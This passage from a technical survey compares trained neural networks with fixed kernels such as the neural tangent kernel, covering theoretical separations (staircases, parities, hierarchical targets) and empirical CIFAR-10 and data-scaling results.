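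For a neuron with weights w, the first gradient step moves w along the average of yσ'(w·x)x. The components of x perpendicular to both u and w average to zero. The remainder lies mostly along u, and its size is the correlation between y and u·x times the average slope of σ, which is ½ for a ReLU. Before this step, a random neuron in 10,000 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.01 with u. If the step is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, nearly every neuron will then point along u or −u.

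This takes a number of examples proportional to d. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d, mostly in irrelevant directions, so averaging n of them leaves noise of length about √(d/n). The signal does not shrink with d, so it exceeds the noise once n is several times d. If g has no linear part, the strongest signal usually comes from its quadratic part and is proportional to u·w, which is about 1/√d. Matching the noise to this smaller signal takes about d² examples.

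After the step, the remaining problem is one-dimensional. Neurons that respond to u·x with different biases can be combined into almost any function g, and finding the output weights takes few examples. Training those weights is linear regression on features, as in a kernel method, but the first step built the features from the labels.

In 2022, Damian and co-authors proved that one gradient step can find several directions at once when the labels are low-degree polynomials of them, and Ba and co-authors studied how the learning rate affects the benefit of one step. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, turned the idea into a general method. They show that if the hidden weights are frozen after the first step, the network's loss approaches the best loss that any output layer of limited size can reach on those neurons as the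 number of further steps and the amount of data grow.

They extend the argument to networks whose hidden layer keeps training. They call a direction a gradient feature if the first gradients of randomly initialised neurons point near it often and strongly enough. When the data form three Gaussian clusters, for instance, the gradient features point towards the three cluster centres. Getting a guarantee for a new problem requires working out its gradient features and checking how well a network built from them could do.

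### A single neuron

One of the simplest problems that separates networks from fixed kernels is learning the target σ(w*·x), a single neuron with unknown weights w*. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on one neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, with an error of order (d log d)/n when there are n examples. Only the d entries of w* are unknown, and gradient descent turns the neuron's weights towards w*.

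A rotation-invariant kernel runs into the degree barrier. If σ is not a polynomial, it has components of arbitrarily high degree, so some error remains at any fixed power of d. For a ReLU neuron, the leftover error can be calculated from σ's expansion in Hermite polynomials:

| Number of examples | Lowest possible kernel error, relative to predicting zero |
|---|---|
| Between d and d² | 18% |
| Between d² and d⁴ | 2.3% |
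| Between d⁴ and d⁶ | 0.9% |

With d = 1,000, there are about 40 billion independent functions of degree four, so reducing the kernel's error from 2.3% to 0.9% takes tens of billions of examples. But the kernel achieves most of its reduction in error with only a few million. This separation therefore matters for high accuracy and would make little difference to someone who needed only a rough predictor.

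It also covers only rotation-invariant kernels. Yehudai and Shamir proved a lower bound for the same kind of target that holds even for exponentially many random features, if an adversary may choose w* after seeing the features. But Malach and colleagues point out that this lower bound requires a neuron with a bias term, while the guarantees for gradient descent covered only neurons without one. The two results together therefore do not prove a separation.

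### Staircases

Abbe and colleagues compare two functions of three unknown bits among d:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Every linear method, whatever its features, needs on the order of d³ examples for either function. The counting argument extends to the second function if we keep only the degree-three part of both the target and the predictors. The predictors still span at most n dimensions, and the target's last term can be any three-bit parity. With d = 100 there are 161,700 of these parities, so a linear method with 10,000 examples captures at most about 6% of the last term on average.

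A two-layer network in the mean-field scaling learns the second function from a number of examples proportional to d, but not the first. The reason is visible in how a neuron's weights on the three bits, u₁, u₂ and u₃, start to grow. Early in training, uᵢ changes in proportion to the average of

target × σ'(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + u₃z₃) × zᵢ.

All three weights start close to zero, where σ' is nearly constant. Of the three coordinates, only z₁ is correlated with the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, so u₁ grows first. As u₁ grows, so does a term in σ' proportional to u₁z₁. The average for u₂ then includes the correlation between the target and z₁z₂, so u₂ grows too. With both u₁ and u₂ nonzero, σ' also contains a term proportional to z₁z₂, and the correlation between the target and z₁z₂z₃ makes u₃ grow.

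If we remove the middle term, the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ and the process stops after u₁ grows. The weight u₂ can start growing only if u₃ is already nonzero, and u₃ only if u₂ is, so both stay near zero and the network learns z₁ but not z₁z₂z₃.

Abbe and colleagues call the condition the merged-staircase property. A target function has it if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. They proved that, in their setting, a function must have this property to be learnable from order d examples, and that functions with the property are learnable for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if bit 1 is swapped with bit 2 and bit 3 with bit 4. Training then keeps the weights on bits 1 and 2 equal, and also those on bits 3 and 4, so the network cannot learn that bit 1 is multiplied by bit 3 rather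 than bit 4.

In the proof, training updates the hidden layer first and then the output layer. The second phase is a linear problem with a fixed kernel defined by the learned hidden neurons, and the main difficulty is showing that this kernel can represent the target. A kernel method could therefore do the second phase if given the features learned in the first.

The constant in "order d" is very large. For P relevant bits, the proof gives a number of examples proportional to e^(e^P) × d, and for three bits e^(e^P) is already about 500 million. Networks seem to need far fewer examples in practice. In a simulation with 100 bits and 100 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on a four-step staircase, and the network learned the terms one after another, from lowest degree to highest.

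If the number of steps grows slowly enough with d, the network still needs only polynomially many examples, while every linear method needs superpolynomially many. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025), later work extended the analysis to targets that add several new bits at once and found that a larger "leap" requires more examples and time.

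### Hierarchies of features

The staircase networks have one hidden layer. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) constructed targets for which the advantage comes from many layers learning together. Each layer of the target applies quadratic functions to the outputs of earlier layers, so after L layers the target is a polynomial of degree 2^L. They proved that a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns these targets to error ε, with the time and number of examples both polynomial in d/ε. Any kernel method needs either d^Ω(2^L) examples or that much time, even to reach an error of d^(−0.01).

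The network divides the task into quadratic problems. It first finds a rough approximation of degree four, then uses the features it found to fit one of degree eight, and so on. Each stage needs only polynomially many examples because it learns a quadratic function of known features.

Learning one layer at a time and then freezing it would not work, as their example shows:

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

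The useful intermediate feature is x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. But if the lower layers train alone, they are optimized for the best degree-four fit to the whole target, including the part in brackets. They might learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which has x₃ mixed into it, and the error would affect every later layer. When all the layers train together, the higher ones gradually fit the part in brackets. This removes it from what the lower layers have to fit, and their features move back to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction and consider it the main contribution of their paper.

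They also looked for it in AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images. They trained the first layer for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) with the other convolutional layers frozen, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers, the first layer's features improved again. This shows on real images that lower layers benefit from training together with higher ones, although it doesn't show that the images have the structure the theorem assumes.

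The theorem holds only under restrictive conditions: the neurons compute squares, the training algorithm is modified, and each layer of the target contributes much less than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li defend the last condition with measurements on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of the images correctly and increasing the depth from 7 to 8 adds less than 1%. The number of layers must also grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. With base-2 logarithms, log log d is below 5 even for a million inputs, so we can conclude little from the theorem about networks with a hundred layers.

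Later papers relax some of these limits or study simpler settings. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) proves that, for Gaussian inputs and targets built from a sequence of ever smaller subspaces, each stage of feature learning reduces the effective dimension of the problem left for the next. Deep networks therefore need far fewer examples than shallow ones in this setting. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) presents learnable models of any depth. Networks of logarithmic depth can express all the models in the earlier work it reviews, and two-layer networks can express nearly all of them. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) still calls a rigorous, quantitative explanation of the advantage of depth a central open problem.

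### Parities with biased bits

In nearly all the separations before 2021, a kernel could still do much better than predicting zero. Malach and colleagues asked whether this is necessary, since gradient descent might only amplify an advantage that the tangent kernel already has. They measured that advantage by the edge, which is how far a predictor's loss falls below the loss of always predicting zero. With labels of 1 and −1 and a loss of half the squared error, always predicting zero has a loss of ½, so a predictor with loss ½ − γ has an edge of γ.

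Their first problem is a parity of k unknown bits with a slightly modified input distribution. The bits take values ±1. With probability 1 − α they are uniform, and with probability α each bit is biased towards 1, with an average of ½. In the biased case, the label is correlated with every bit. The average of label times bit is four times larger for a relevant bit, 1/2^(k−1), than for an irrelevant one, 1/2^(k+1).

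The network they analyse is unusual in that its output is roughly linear in the bits while its weights are small, but becomes the product of the corresponding bits once some weights exceed 3/d. One gradient step of the right size gives each relevant bit a weight of about 4/d and every other bit about 1/d, so the network then computes the parity exactly. With k = log₂ d, the gradient used in this step must be about as accurate as an estimate from d⁴/α² examples.

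A kernel can use the same weak correlations, but it can't turn them into a product. By the counting argument, for some choice of the k bits, the edge of a kernel with p features is at most

α/2 + p/(2M),

where M is the number of possible parities. The first term comes from the inputs that lean, and one can make it as small as one likes. So gradient descent can reach zero error when no kernel of polynomial size has more than a tiny edge.

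Malach and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network of 128 hidden neurons, using parities of 7 out of 128 input bits. There are about 95 billion such parities, and the network's tangent kernel has fewer than 20,000 features, so p/(2M) is about one in ten million. Whenever α was above zero, the network learned the parity, while its tangent kernel could do little better than predicting zero.

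### When must the kernel have an edge?

In that example, the tangent kernel's edge is tiny but not zero. Malach and colleagues proved that the edge is always nonzero if the network's output starts at zero on every input, which they call an unbiased initialization.

Suppose that training is gradient descent with an error of up to τ in each gradient, and that it succeeds only if it works whatever those errors are. Let C² be the largest possible value of the squared gradient length plus the squared output. If training from an unbiased start succeeds, the tangent kernel at the start has an edge of at least τ²/(2C²).

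The first step of the proof is that the true gradient at the start of training must have length at least τ. If it were shorter, zero would be an acceptable estimate of it, and training might never leave the starting point. The network and its linear expansion have the same gradient at the start, so a gradient step also reduces the linear model's loss. With the best step size, that loss falls by at least τ²/(2C²).

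Estimating a gradient from m examples gives τ of about C/√m, which makes the guaranteed edge about 1/(2m). With 10,000 examples, this means a loss of 0.49995 instead of 0.5. The theorem therefore rules out an edge of exactly zero but guarantees very little more.

The conclusion fails if the starting output is not zero. To show this, Malach and colleagues constructed "leaky" parities, in which any set of at least two bits may be relevant. Most of the inputs are drawn uniformly at random and labelled with the parity of their relevant bits. The rest, a fraction α, are copies of one input, which has 1 at every relevant bit and −1 at every irrelevant bit, and their labels are random. These copies give no information about how labels depend on inputs, but they shift the average of every relevant bit to α and that of every irrelevant bit to −α.

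Now suppose the network outputs −1 everywhere at the start. Its output is then too low on about half of the inputs and right on the rest, so gradient descent raises the output. It raises the weight on each bit by an amount that depends on that bit's average, which is higher for the relevant bits. One step is again enough to identify them, and the network reaches a loss of at most α. The tangent kernel at the start, however, has an edge of exactly zero, because no single bit is correlated with the label.

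Other kernels do no better if they have to be chosen without knowing the input distribution. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ leaky parities, and a kernel with a billion features has an edge of less than 10⁻²¹ on some of them. The network itself could not learn the problem if its output started at zero. The first theorem would then apply, and learning would require the tangent kernel to have an edge that the counting argument rules out. Subtracting the initial output, a common way to simplify the theory of lazy training, can therefore make a learnable problem unlearnable.

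A kernel chosen with knowledge of the input distribution can do better. Malach and colleagues construct one by running gradient descent with every label set to zero and averaging the tangent kernels at the weights reached after each step. Suppose that none of these kernels has a noticeable edge on the real labels. The real labels then change each gradient by less than τ, so training could follow the same path as with zero labels. But the function at the end of that path belongs to the last tangent kernel, so if training succeeds, that kernel must have an edge, which contradicts the assumption.

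In the table, γ is the edge that gradient descent reaches and T is the number of steps.

| Network's starting output | Kernel | Edge of the kernel if gradient descent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Tangent kernel at the start | At least τ²/(2C²) |
| Not zero | Tangent kernel at the start | Can be exactly zero |
| Not zero | Average kernel built from the input distribution | At least the smaller of γ/(T + 1) and τ²/(2C²) |
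| Not zero | Any kernel of polynomial size, chosen without the input distribution | Can be exponentially small |

The leak limits what the leaky parities prove, because a kernel built from unlabelled data still counts as fixed. Someone with enough unlabelled examples could identify the relevant bits from their averages and build a kernel with the parity as a feature. Unlabelled data don't help with the biased parities, because their input distribution is the same whichever bits are relevant.

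### Transformers and training on easier steps

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR* proves that transformers can learn the XOR of two unknown bits out of d with a number of parameters that grows like a power of log d. Such a model's starting tangent kernel has one feature per parameter, so by the counting argument the model can't be doing kernel regression with that kernel. With 1,000 bits and 1,000 parameters, the kernel would capture at most 0.2% of the target on average. A larger kernel could still learn XOR from about d² examples, so the gap between transformers and kernels is polynomial.

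Training data can make harder tasks learnable by including easier versions or intermediate steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task in which a transformer must compose k hidden permutations of N items with others given in the input. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, but a statistical-query learner with polynomial computing time needs N^Ω(k) examples. Training on easier compositions first provides the intermediate steps needed to learn the harder ones. The paper also describes earlier work in which a one-layer transformer learns k-bit parities from a polynomial number of examples because its training data include the intermediate products.

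*RL for Reasoning* uses the same idea in sequence models that have to output parities of three bits. Supervised training fails when the number of examples is proportional to the sequence length. Revealing part of the answer leaves a parity of two bits, which the models can learn from that many examples.

These results show what makes a task learnable by gradient descent, but they are weaker evidence of a gap between networks and kernels. A kernel method given the intermediate products as labels could also learn a parity in stages, using about d² examples for each product of two values.

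*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) compares a pretrained GPT-2 model with a kernel method and a neural network that were trained on the prompt alone. The tasks have the form g(u·x), with u drawn from a small subspace of the inputs. After pretraining on many such tasks, the transformer learned new ones from a number of prompt examples that hardly depended on the input dimension d, unlike the other two methods. But only the transformer was pretrained on tasks that reveal the subspace. Someone could extract the subspace from those same tasks and build it into a kernel before seeing the new labels.

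*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) argues that a simplified form of attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, always learns features at practical sizes. This result, if correct, would be evidence against claim 2 for such models, but it does not identify a task on which fixed kernels fail.

### Are the problems too artificial?

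Malach and colleagues call their problems "artificially extreme". Their proofs use a single large gradient step and a network with most of its weights fixed by hand. In the experiment, an ordinary ReLU network without this special architecture behaves the same way, which partly answers the concern that the setup is artificial. Networks also plausibly do something similar on other problems, choosing the relevant inputs by their simple correlations and then combining them in a complicated way.

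The assumptions about the inputs are harder to defend. All the guarantees for gradient descent assume a convenient distribution, such as uniform bits or Gaussian coordinates, and parities that networks can learn on biased bits become hard again when the bits are unbiased. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* proved that random features can approximate any target that networks can learn under every input distribution. A network's large advantage therefore depends on the inputs as well as the target, and the theorems alone cannot establish that photographs or text have the structure that networks need.

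These problems are artificial partly because the claim is so strong. Proving that every fixed kernel fails requires a large family of targets that are all equally plausible beforehand. With a single target, M is 1 and the counting argument gives no useful bound, because a kernel could have that target as a feature. The labels of CIFAR-10 are a single target, and a theorem about one such task can rule out particular kernels, such as rotation-invariant ones, but not all kernels.

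Kernels also do better on the more natural of these problems. A single ReLU neuron is a natural target, and for moderate d a kernel gets within 2.3% on it with a feasible amount of data. To reduce a kernel's advantage over guessing to almost zero, theorists have had to choose the target from billions of parities. The separations refute claim 3, but they don't show how much accuracy a good fixed kernel loses on an ordinary dataset.

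## How close do fixed kernels come to trained networks on real data?

The counting argument doesn't show how well a fixed kernel will do on a real dataset. Finding out requires computing the kernel, fitting it to the same examples as a network, and comparing the test errors. Most of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so random guessing gets 10% right.

### The exact kernel of a convolutional network

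In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for computing the exact kernel of a convolutional network with pooling. Researchers had previously thought this computation infeasible for a dataset as large as CIFAR-10. They ran kernel regression with the infinite NTK on the full training set and trained finite networks of the same design for comparison. The finite networks had no batch normalisation (rescaling activations during training) or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), because the kernel had neither.

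They tested designs with and without global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the output layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
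| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about 10 points higher than earlier fixed kernels. With pooling and at least four layers, the network was ahead by 5 to 7 points. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate up to six layers and less accurate beyond that, because extra layers raised the network's accuracy from 60% to 76% but hardly improved the kernel's. This is consistent with Bietti and Bach's theorem that depth adds little to a fixed kernel, although the theorem covers only fully connected networks.

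### Small datasets

Kernel regression has no random starting weights to add noise to its predictions, which should help most when examples are scarce. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested this on 90 small classification tasks from the UCI repository, a standard collection of datasets. They used the NTK in a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the same weighted sum of kernel values as kernel regression but with a different loss. It averaged 81.95% accuracy, against 81.56% for random forests (the previous best method), 81.03% for a Gaussian kernel and about 81% for finite networks. On every task, the NTK and the network scored within 5 points of each other.

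The NTK's lead over the Gaussian kernel disappeared in a retest. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, tuned both kernels on four validation splits per dataset instead of one, which makes the choice of settings less noisy. The NTK then averaged 83.2% and the Gaussian kernel 83.4%. So fixed kernels do well on small tabular datasets, but a kernel derived from a network seems to have no special advantage there.

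Arora and colleagues also trained on small random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 images, a 14-layer convolutional NTK got 36.6% right and a 34-layer residual network got 33.2%. With 1,280 images, the network led slightly, 49.1% to 48.9%. The kernel may have done better at 320 images partly because it is hard to train a network on so few. On similar subsets, Shankar and colleagues found that a plain convolutional network did much worse than the NTK, but the same network with batch normalisation beat both the NTK and their own kernel.

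### How much depends on the way the network trains

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, started with networks trained much as the limit theorem assumes, with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. They then added common training techniques, separately and in combination. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional networks eight layers of 512 channels. This table of CIFAR-10 accuracies uses the NNGP kernel, which is the kernel of a network with frozen hidden layers.

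| Architecture | Network, basic training | Kernel, basic | Network, all techniques | Kernel, all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.6 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 84.8 |

For the networks, "all techniques" means data augmentation, a large learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) and early stopping. For the kernels, it means augmentation and whitening (an adjustment to the images). Under basic training, the kernel outperforms the network for two of the three architectures. With all the techniques, the network outperforms the kernel for all three, although by only 2 points with pooling.

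The NNGP kernel usually did better than the NTK, even though, of the two, only the NTK accounts for the training of the hidden layers. This is some evidence against the view that the NTK captures what makes deep learning work.

The fully connected networks were less accurate than their kernel mainly because of random variation between networks. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starting weights raised accuracy from 46% to 58%, about the same as the kernel's. The limit theorem predicts this, because averaging removes what remains of each network's random starting output. But averaging the pooled convolutional networks raised their accuracy to about 85%, well above the 78% of the kernel fitted to the same images.

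These averages also test a finding by Mingard and co-authors that, on simple tasks, trained networks resemble samples from a Gaussian process posterior. If that were true in general, the average of many trained networks would be close to the posterior mean, which is the prediction of NNGP kernel regression. In accuracy, the two are close for the fully connected networks (58.1% against 58.6%) but differ by about 7 points for the pooled networks. Simple tasks also make differences hard to detect. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shankar and colleagues measured 99.5% accuracy for both a convolutional network and its kernel, so the two must agree on at least 99% of the test images, however differently they learned.

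Convolutional networks without pooling gained the most from better training. Weight decay and early stopping alone raised their accuracy from 61% to 76%. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty with the NTK corresponds to pulling them towards their starting values, so weight decay takes a network out of the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues suggest that the network can then benefit from applying the same filter at every position, which provably doesn't affect the output in the infinite-width limit without pooling. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

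They also trained the linear expansion of a finite pooled network. After more than 10 million steps, it still fitted less than 90% of its training images, and its test accuracy was about 70%, below the 77% of the infinite NTK. The lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues had the same problem.

### Kernels built by hand

A fixed kernel doesn't have to be the NTK of anything. Shankar and colleagues built one directly, copying the layout of a simple ten-layer convolutional network called Myrtle. It starts by scoring every pixel of one image against every pixel of the other, using the inner product of their colours. The kernel then repeats three operations:

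- **Convolution** adds up the scores of neighbouring pixels in 3 by 3 patches.
- **Pooling** averages the scores over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, which shrinks the table of scores.
- **A nonlinear step** replaces each score with the value that a ReLU or Gaussian kernel would give.

The result is a single number for each pair of images. The version with the Gaussian step was the most accurate, although it does not correspond to any finite network.

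| Training images | Kernel | Myrtle network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 91.2 |
| Original and mirror images | 89.8 | 93.4 |
| Mirror images, random crops and cutouts | too expensive | 96.0 |

On the same images, the kernel comes within 3 or 4 points of the network. This comparison slightly favors the kernel, because Shankar and colleagues chose one setting by its accuracy on the test images, which added about 0.3 points. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of 2,000 test images, where the kernel trained with mirror images scored 78.3% and the corresponding network scored 84.8%.

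The kernel also depended more than the network on whitening, which rescales images so that directions with little variance count for more. Without whitening, the accuracy of a five-layer version of the kernel fell from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the matching network's accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 87.8%. A fixed kernel learns high-variance directions first, and whitening corrects this order by hand, whereas the network can correct it during training.

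In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used data augmentation to expand CIFAR-10 twentyfold, to a million images. A tuned Myrtle kernel then reached 91.2% accuracy, the highest published for a pure kernel method at the time. The Myrtle network reaches the same accuracy when trained on the original 50,000 images. With augmentation, the network's error rate is 4.0%, less than half the kernel's 8.8%.

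Other results in the same paper are better for kernels. A Myrtle kernel trained on 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m classified 89.5% of new CIFAR-5m images correctly, and an 18-layer residual network trained on the same collection classified 89.4% correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, the kernel reached 44.7%, while two networks trained without augmentation had reached 43.1% and 45.4%. On six versions of a task of predicting the fitness of mutated virus proteins, the kernels beat the best reported method on three and lost on three.

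These results suggest that a good fixed kernel can reach most of a convolutional network's accuracy on small images. They support claim 3 more than claim 2, because the best kernels are not the networks' own tangent kernels. Shankar and colleagues also copied the Myrtle kernel's layout from a network, partly because trained networks with that layout perform well, so the kernel's design used some knowledge of what works on photographs before the kernel was fitted to any labels.

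### The cost of the kernel matrix

Exact kernel regression needs a table of the scores K(x, x') for every pair of training examples. For 50,000 images, the table has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. For 5 million images, it has 25 trillion entries. Adlam and colleagues stored only half of them, since K(x, x') equals K(x', x), and still needed about 100 terabytes.

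For image kernels with pooling, computing the entries is an even bigger problem. Each entry requires comparing every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other, which is about a million pairs for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Adlam and colleagues put the time to compute the Myrtle kernel for CIFAR-10 at around 300 GPU hours, compared with less than one minute for a Gaussian kernel. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, usually 224 by 224 pixels, so it has about 400 times as many pairs of images as CIFAR-10, and each pair of images has 2,401 times as many pairs of pixels. Computing the same kernel for ImageNet would therefore take nearly 300 million GPU hours.

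Solving the equations takes additional time, proportional to n³ if done directly. Adlam and colleagues used an iterative method whose steps each take time proportional to n², and spread the work over many machines. Approximations of the kernel matrix that need less computation lost a lot of accuracy on 1.6 million images. A network processes its examples in small batches, so one pass through twice as many examples takes only twice as long. Shankar and colleagues estimate that making 100 altered copies of each image would make the kernel matrix 10,000 times larger and could make the regression a million times slower.

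The evidence comes mostly from small images and from tables with a few thousand rows. Nobody can run the same comparison on the text that large language models learn from, because the kernel matrix for a trillion examples would have 10²⁴ entries. A gap of 3 points on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of the gap on that text. The best available substitute is to measure how the gap changes as the training set grows.

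### How fast the error falls with more data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this on a two-class task, telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They compared three models:

- a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer
- the empirical NTK of that network at initialisation
- the infinite NTK of the same architecture.

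All three models used squared loss and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with the same learning rate and batch size, and training stopped at each model's lowest test error. The networks had a factor of 1/√N in every layer, so the three models would become identical at infinite width.

In each case, the test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training images and β is the data-scaling exponent. If this law held exactly, halving the error would take 2^(1/β) times as much data.

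| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to quarter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much | 1,800 times as much |
| Infinite NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much | 670 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much | 91 times as much |

Small differences in the exponent therefore make a large difference to how much data a model needs. To make a quarter as many errors as it would with 1,000 images, the network would need about 91,000 images, and the infinite NTK would need about 670,000.

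The real curves are a little flatter than this. Vyas and colleagues fitted the formula A(1/n + α)^β, where α allows for a minimum error that more data cannot reduce. The network's measured error fell from 11.8% with 1,000 images to 5.5% with 16,000, halving after roughly a twelvefold increase in data.

The second task was to decide whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even. The exponents were 0.19 for the empirical NTK, 0.22 for the infinite NTK and 0.28 for the network. On the dogs and horses, the network's exponent stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 when Vyas and colleagues used the whole training set for each step, removed momentum or trained a wider network without early stopping. Adding the quadratic term of the network's expansion around its starting weights did not close the gap between the kernel and the network.

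This is strong evidence against claim 2 for these tasks, because it compares each network with its own kernel under matched training. It doesn't test claim 3, and Vyas and colleagues say that some other kernel might do better. Experiments by Adlam and colleagues with up to 5 million training images give some support to that possibility, because the exponent rose as the kernels became more elaborate, from fully connected to convolutional to Myrtle.

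### What happens when the network gets wider

If real networks were nearly at the kernel limit, making them wider would change little. Vyas and colleagues found exponents of 0.276 for networks with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 for networks with 1,024, both well above the infinite NTK's 0.213. They then fixed the training set at 4,000 images and varied the width. As width increased, the network's error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite NTK, while the empirical NTK's error fell steadily towards the same value. The rise in the network's error was clearer on the house numbers, where they used 1,000 images and could widen a five-layer network to 4,096 channels.

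The limit theorem makes a decline of this kind unavoidable, because a network that beats its infinite-width kernel must get worse at some width as it converges to that kernel. When the kernel is the better predictor, widening should help, and Lee and colleagues found that it does for fully connected networks. Their pooled networks also kept improving with width, even though the corresponding kernel performed worse. This need not contradict the theorem, because the width at which a network starts to resemble its kernel grows with the training set, and they trained on 45,000 images rather than 4,000. The argument applies only to the 1/√N scaling, not to µP.

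Infinitely wide Bayesian networks have also performed much worse than the best finite networks. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, attributes this to the infinite networks' fixed kernel and proposes restoring some flexibility by adding narrow layers, called bottlenecks, between the infinitely wide ones.

More recently, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* that the equivalence between wide networks and their kernels doesn't hold well in practice. They trained fully connected networks with 10,000 neurons per hidden layer on simulated data with 15 inputs. The networks' average error was 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with about 0.063 for regression with most versions of the NTK. Adding the second layer reduced the networks' error by 7% but barely changed the error for those NTKs.

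The experiment doesn't establish this. Liu and colleagues drew the labels from a Gaussian process whose covariance was an NTK, so regression with that kernel was the best possible predictor and the network could at most match it. That explains the raw gap only if the network fell short of its limit. Unfinished training is a likely reason, since components with small eigenvalues take very long to learn at a small learning rate. The two-layer network also trained for 6,000 passes through the data and the one-layer network for only 3,000, which could explain the improvement from the second layer. The 2019 experiments on the limit theorem showed a close match at a similar width.

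### Is the optimiser to blame?

The learning rate explains part of the difference between networks and kernels. When Vyas and colleagues trained their Myrtle network with a learning rate a thousand times smaller, its exponent dropped from 0.307 to 0.204, slightly below the infinite NTK's. With 4,000 images, the slowly trained network did worse than the infinite NTK but better than its own empirical NTK. On a synthetic task, they could lower the learning rate until the results stopped changing, and the network still beat both kernels. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiment at other widths, so we don't know how much of the network's advantage on photographs would remain at very small learning rates.

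Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that kernels do badly at least partly because they correspond to a weak optimiser, and that the lack of feature learning matters less than people think. The standard NTK describes plain gradient descent, whereas most large models are trained with Adam. Sernau derives a kernel method based on a slightly modified Adam.

Sernau offers a proof and an experiment. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every possible neuron, so the output layer can raise the weights of useful neurons and lower those of useless ones. Sernau proves that this can reproduce any change that training the hidden weights would make. The proof covers which functions the model can represent, but not how many examples it needs to learn them.

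The counting argument still applies to the new method, because the optimiser changes only the weights in the sum of kernel values. With squared loss and an invertible Gram matrix, only one such sum passes through all the training points, so the new method and plain gradient descent would reach the same function if both trained until they fitted the data. A better optimiser can reach that function sooner, or stop earlier at a better one.

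Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on web text for 40,000 steps, replacing its fully connected blocks with several alternatives. The standard kernel did worse than ordinary blocks with frozen features. Neither learns features in those blocks, so something else must explain the gap. The Adam-like kernel largely closed it, which is good evidence that the optimiser matters when training stops long before the model has fitted its data, as it usually does for language models.

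However, the Adam-like kernel matched the blocks with frozen features, not the fully trained ones. Sernau expects all of them to converge at infinite width but did not test this. The comparison by Vyas and colleagues also suggests that the optimiser is not the full explanation. Their network and kernels all used the same optimiser, yet the network's error still fell faster with more data than the kernels' did.

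## Does the kernel stay fixed during training and fine-tuning?

Most of the tangent kernels compared with networks so far came from untrained networks. But a finite network has a tangent kernel at every moment of training, so researchers can compute it repeatedly to see how quickly it changes and whether later kernels predict better than the first.

### Measuring the change

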